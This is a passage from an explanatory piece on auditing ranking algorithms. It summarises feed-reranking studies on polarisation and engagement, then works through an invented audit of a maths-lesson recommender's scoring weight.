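The rankings also contained value judgements. In Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, the researchers gave toxicity half the weight of the bridging qualities. The classifiers came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the experiment. Someone who thinks anger is a proper response to injustice might want a much smaller penalty for moral outrage. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic still looks like the best of the five rankings for an operator who cares about both polarisation and users' experiences, because it reduced polarisation without making those experiences significantly worse.

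### Shorter experiments on X and Bluesky

In an earlier study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed feeds only in the last seven. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more, and each group had its own control group.

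People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

| | Piccardi and colleagues | Prosocial Ranking Challenge |
|---|---|---|
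| Participants | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Platforms | X | Facebook, Reddit and X |
| Length | 10 days | About 6 months |
| Main change | Fewer or more hostile political posts | More constructive posts or news, and in one ranking fewer toxic posts |
| Effect | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts | Gap between the two parties 1.5 points smaller |

The two figures measure different things, though they look similar. The Challenge's 1.5 points include cooling towards people's own party, so its effect on feelings about the other party was smaller than that figure suggests. The shorter experiment shows that hostile posts affect these feelings within days. As Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, it does not show whether the effect lasts, and the Challenge's longer test is more informative about that.

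Experiments give different estimates of how much engagement an operator would lose. The preprint of the X experiment, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports slightly less time and fewer likes among people with cleaner feeds. McCrosky, Stalinski and colleagues (2025) found a clearer drop in engagement when they hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Hiding posts without replacing them may reduce engagement more than reordering a feed or adding other content.

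An experiment on Bluesky, a network that allows custom feeds, had a better result for users' experience than the Challenge did. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers gave 2,000 users an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. After the 2024 election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. William Brady, who led the study, told Kellogg Insight in *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". But the team had decided that people who post constantly should have less influence, and those people might object.

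### An audit from start to finish

The following example shows how an auditor can handle such disagreements. The app and all its numbers are invented. It recommends mathematics lessons to secondary school students, and the company that makes it says, "We recommend the lessons that teach students the most, using a balance that teachers and students chose." The app gives each available lesson a score:

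score = w × M + (1 − w) × C

M is the predicted chance that the student will remember the material two weeks later, C is the predicted chance that they will finish the lesson, and the company has set w at 0.6.

The auditors first separate the claims about existence, operation, measurement and value, and then gather evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The app has a formula that rewards learning | Design documents and code | True, but the formula also rewards completion |
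| This formula chooses the lessons | 10,000 logged recommendations, which the auditors recompute | The formula explains 9,500. A separate rule chose the other 500, offering very short lessons to students about to lose a streak |
| M measures what students remember | An independent test of 1,200 students, two weeks after a lesson | Accurate for most, but too high for students who are behind: the app predicted 60% and they scored 46% |
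| Teachers and students chose the balance | Meeting records and interviews | False. A product manager chose 0.6 after an experiment in which it raised the number of completed lessons |
| 0.6 is the right balance | Reasons, and the range of weights that people defend | Evidence alone cannot settle this |

The auditors first correct the faulty predictions, because otherwise they could mistake a measurement error for a disagreement about values. They then ask teachers and students which weights they would defend. Teachers argue for 0.8 because students need to remember the material in their exams, while students argue for 0.5 because unfinished lessons discourage them. The company's 0.6 lies between the two.

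Next, the auditors recompute each choice over the range from 0.5 to 0.8. Here are the choices for two students, Ana and Ben.

| Student and lesson | M | C | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: fractions review | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.650 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ana: new lesson on ratios | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Ben: quick quiz | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.650 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
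| Ben: geometry proof | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Ana gets the lesson on ratios at every weight in the range, so the disagreement between teachers and students doesn't affect her recommendation. She would get the review only if w were below 0.40. Ben's recommendation changes at about 0.615, so he gets the quiz at 0.5 and 0.6 but the proof at 0.8. CK-12's choice between a hint and a paragraph depended on its weight in much the same way.

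The auditors can compare the lessons at just the two ends of the range of weights. Each score changes linearly with w, so a lesson that beats all the others at both ends also beats them everywhere in between. The auditors also have to allow for errors in the predictions. Ana's new lesson leads by only 0.025 at a weight of 0.5, and that lead would disappear if its M were 0.05 too high.

Of the 9,500 recommendations from the formula, 6,200 stay the same across the range of weights, even when the auditors vary the predictions within their margins of error. Another 800 stay the same across the range but change when the predictions vary, so better data could settle them. The other 2,500 depend on the weight.

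For those 2,500 choices, the auditors report that a weight of 0.8 would lead students to remember the material from about 350 more lessons than a weight of 0.5 would, but to finish about 550 fewer. They also report that the weight changes 44% of recommendations for students who are behind, compared with 18% for everyone else, so a disagreement that looks minor on average has a large effect on the students who struggle most.

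The auditors explain why a product manager chose a weight of 0.6 and report that the company's public statement about teachers and students is false. They do not declare any one weight correct. The company could correct the statement and give its real reason for choosing 0.6, adopt a weight through a vote, or let each teacher choose a weight between 0.5 and 0.8.

### Who chooses the range?

One objection is that this method gives auditors influence over values, because they decide whom to ask and which positions count as defensible. If they included a parents' group that argued for a weight of 0.3, Ana's recommendation would become contested too, and the disagreement would look more widespread.

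Operators could abuse the same freedom. If the company hired the auditors, it could tell them to test only weights from 0.5 to 0.6. Ben would get the quiz at both ends of that range, and the company could announce that his recommendation did not depend on anyone's values. If 1,900 of the 2,500 contested choices change only above 0.6, the narrower range would hide more than three quarters of the disagreement.

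Someone other than the company, such as a school board, could set the range before anyone sees the results. Auditors should also publish how many recommendations change at each weight from 0 to 1. A parent who favours 0.3 could then look up its effect without having to persuade the auditors that 0.3 is reasonable. Readers could also easily spot a range that stopped just short of a large change.

Publishing every weight doesn't help people whose concern is missing from the formula. If parents mainly want the app to take up less of the evening, no weighting of memory against completion reflects that. The auditors could add a term for lesson length and rerun the test, but only if they hear about the concern. The test also treats each recommendation separately, although a different lesson today would change which lessons suit the student next week. A trial with real students at two or three weights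 would show whether small differences add up.

The choice of weight also doesn't affect the 500 short lessons that the app offered to protect students' streaks. The auditors should list these lessons separately and ask the company to justify the rule behind them, because people could agree on the ideal value of w and still object to the rule.
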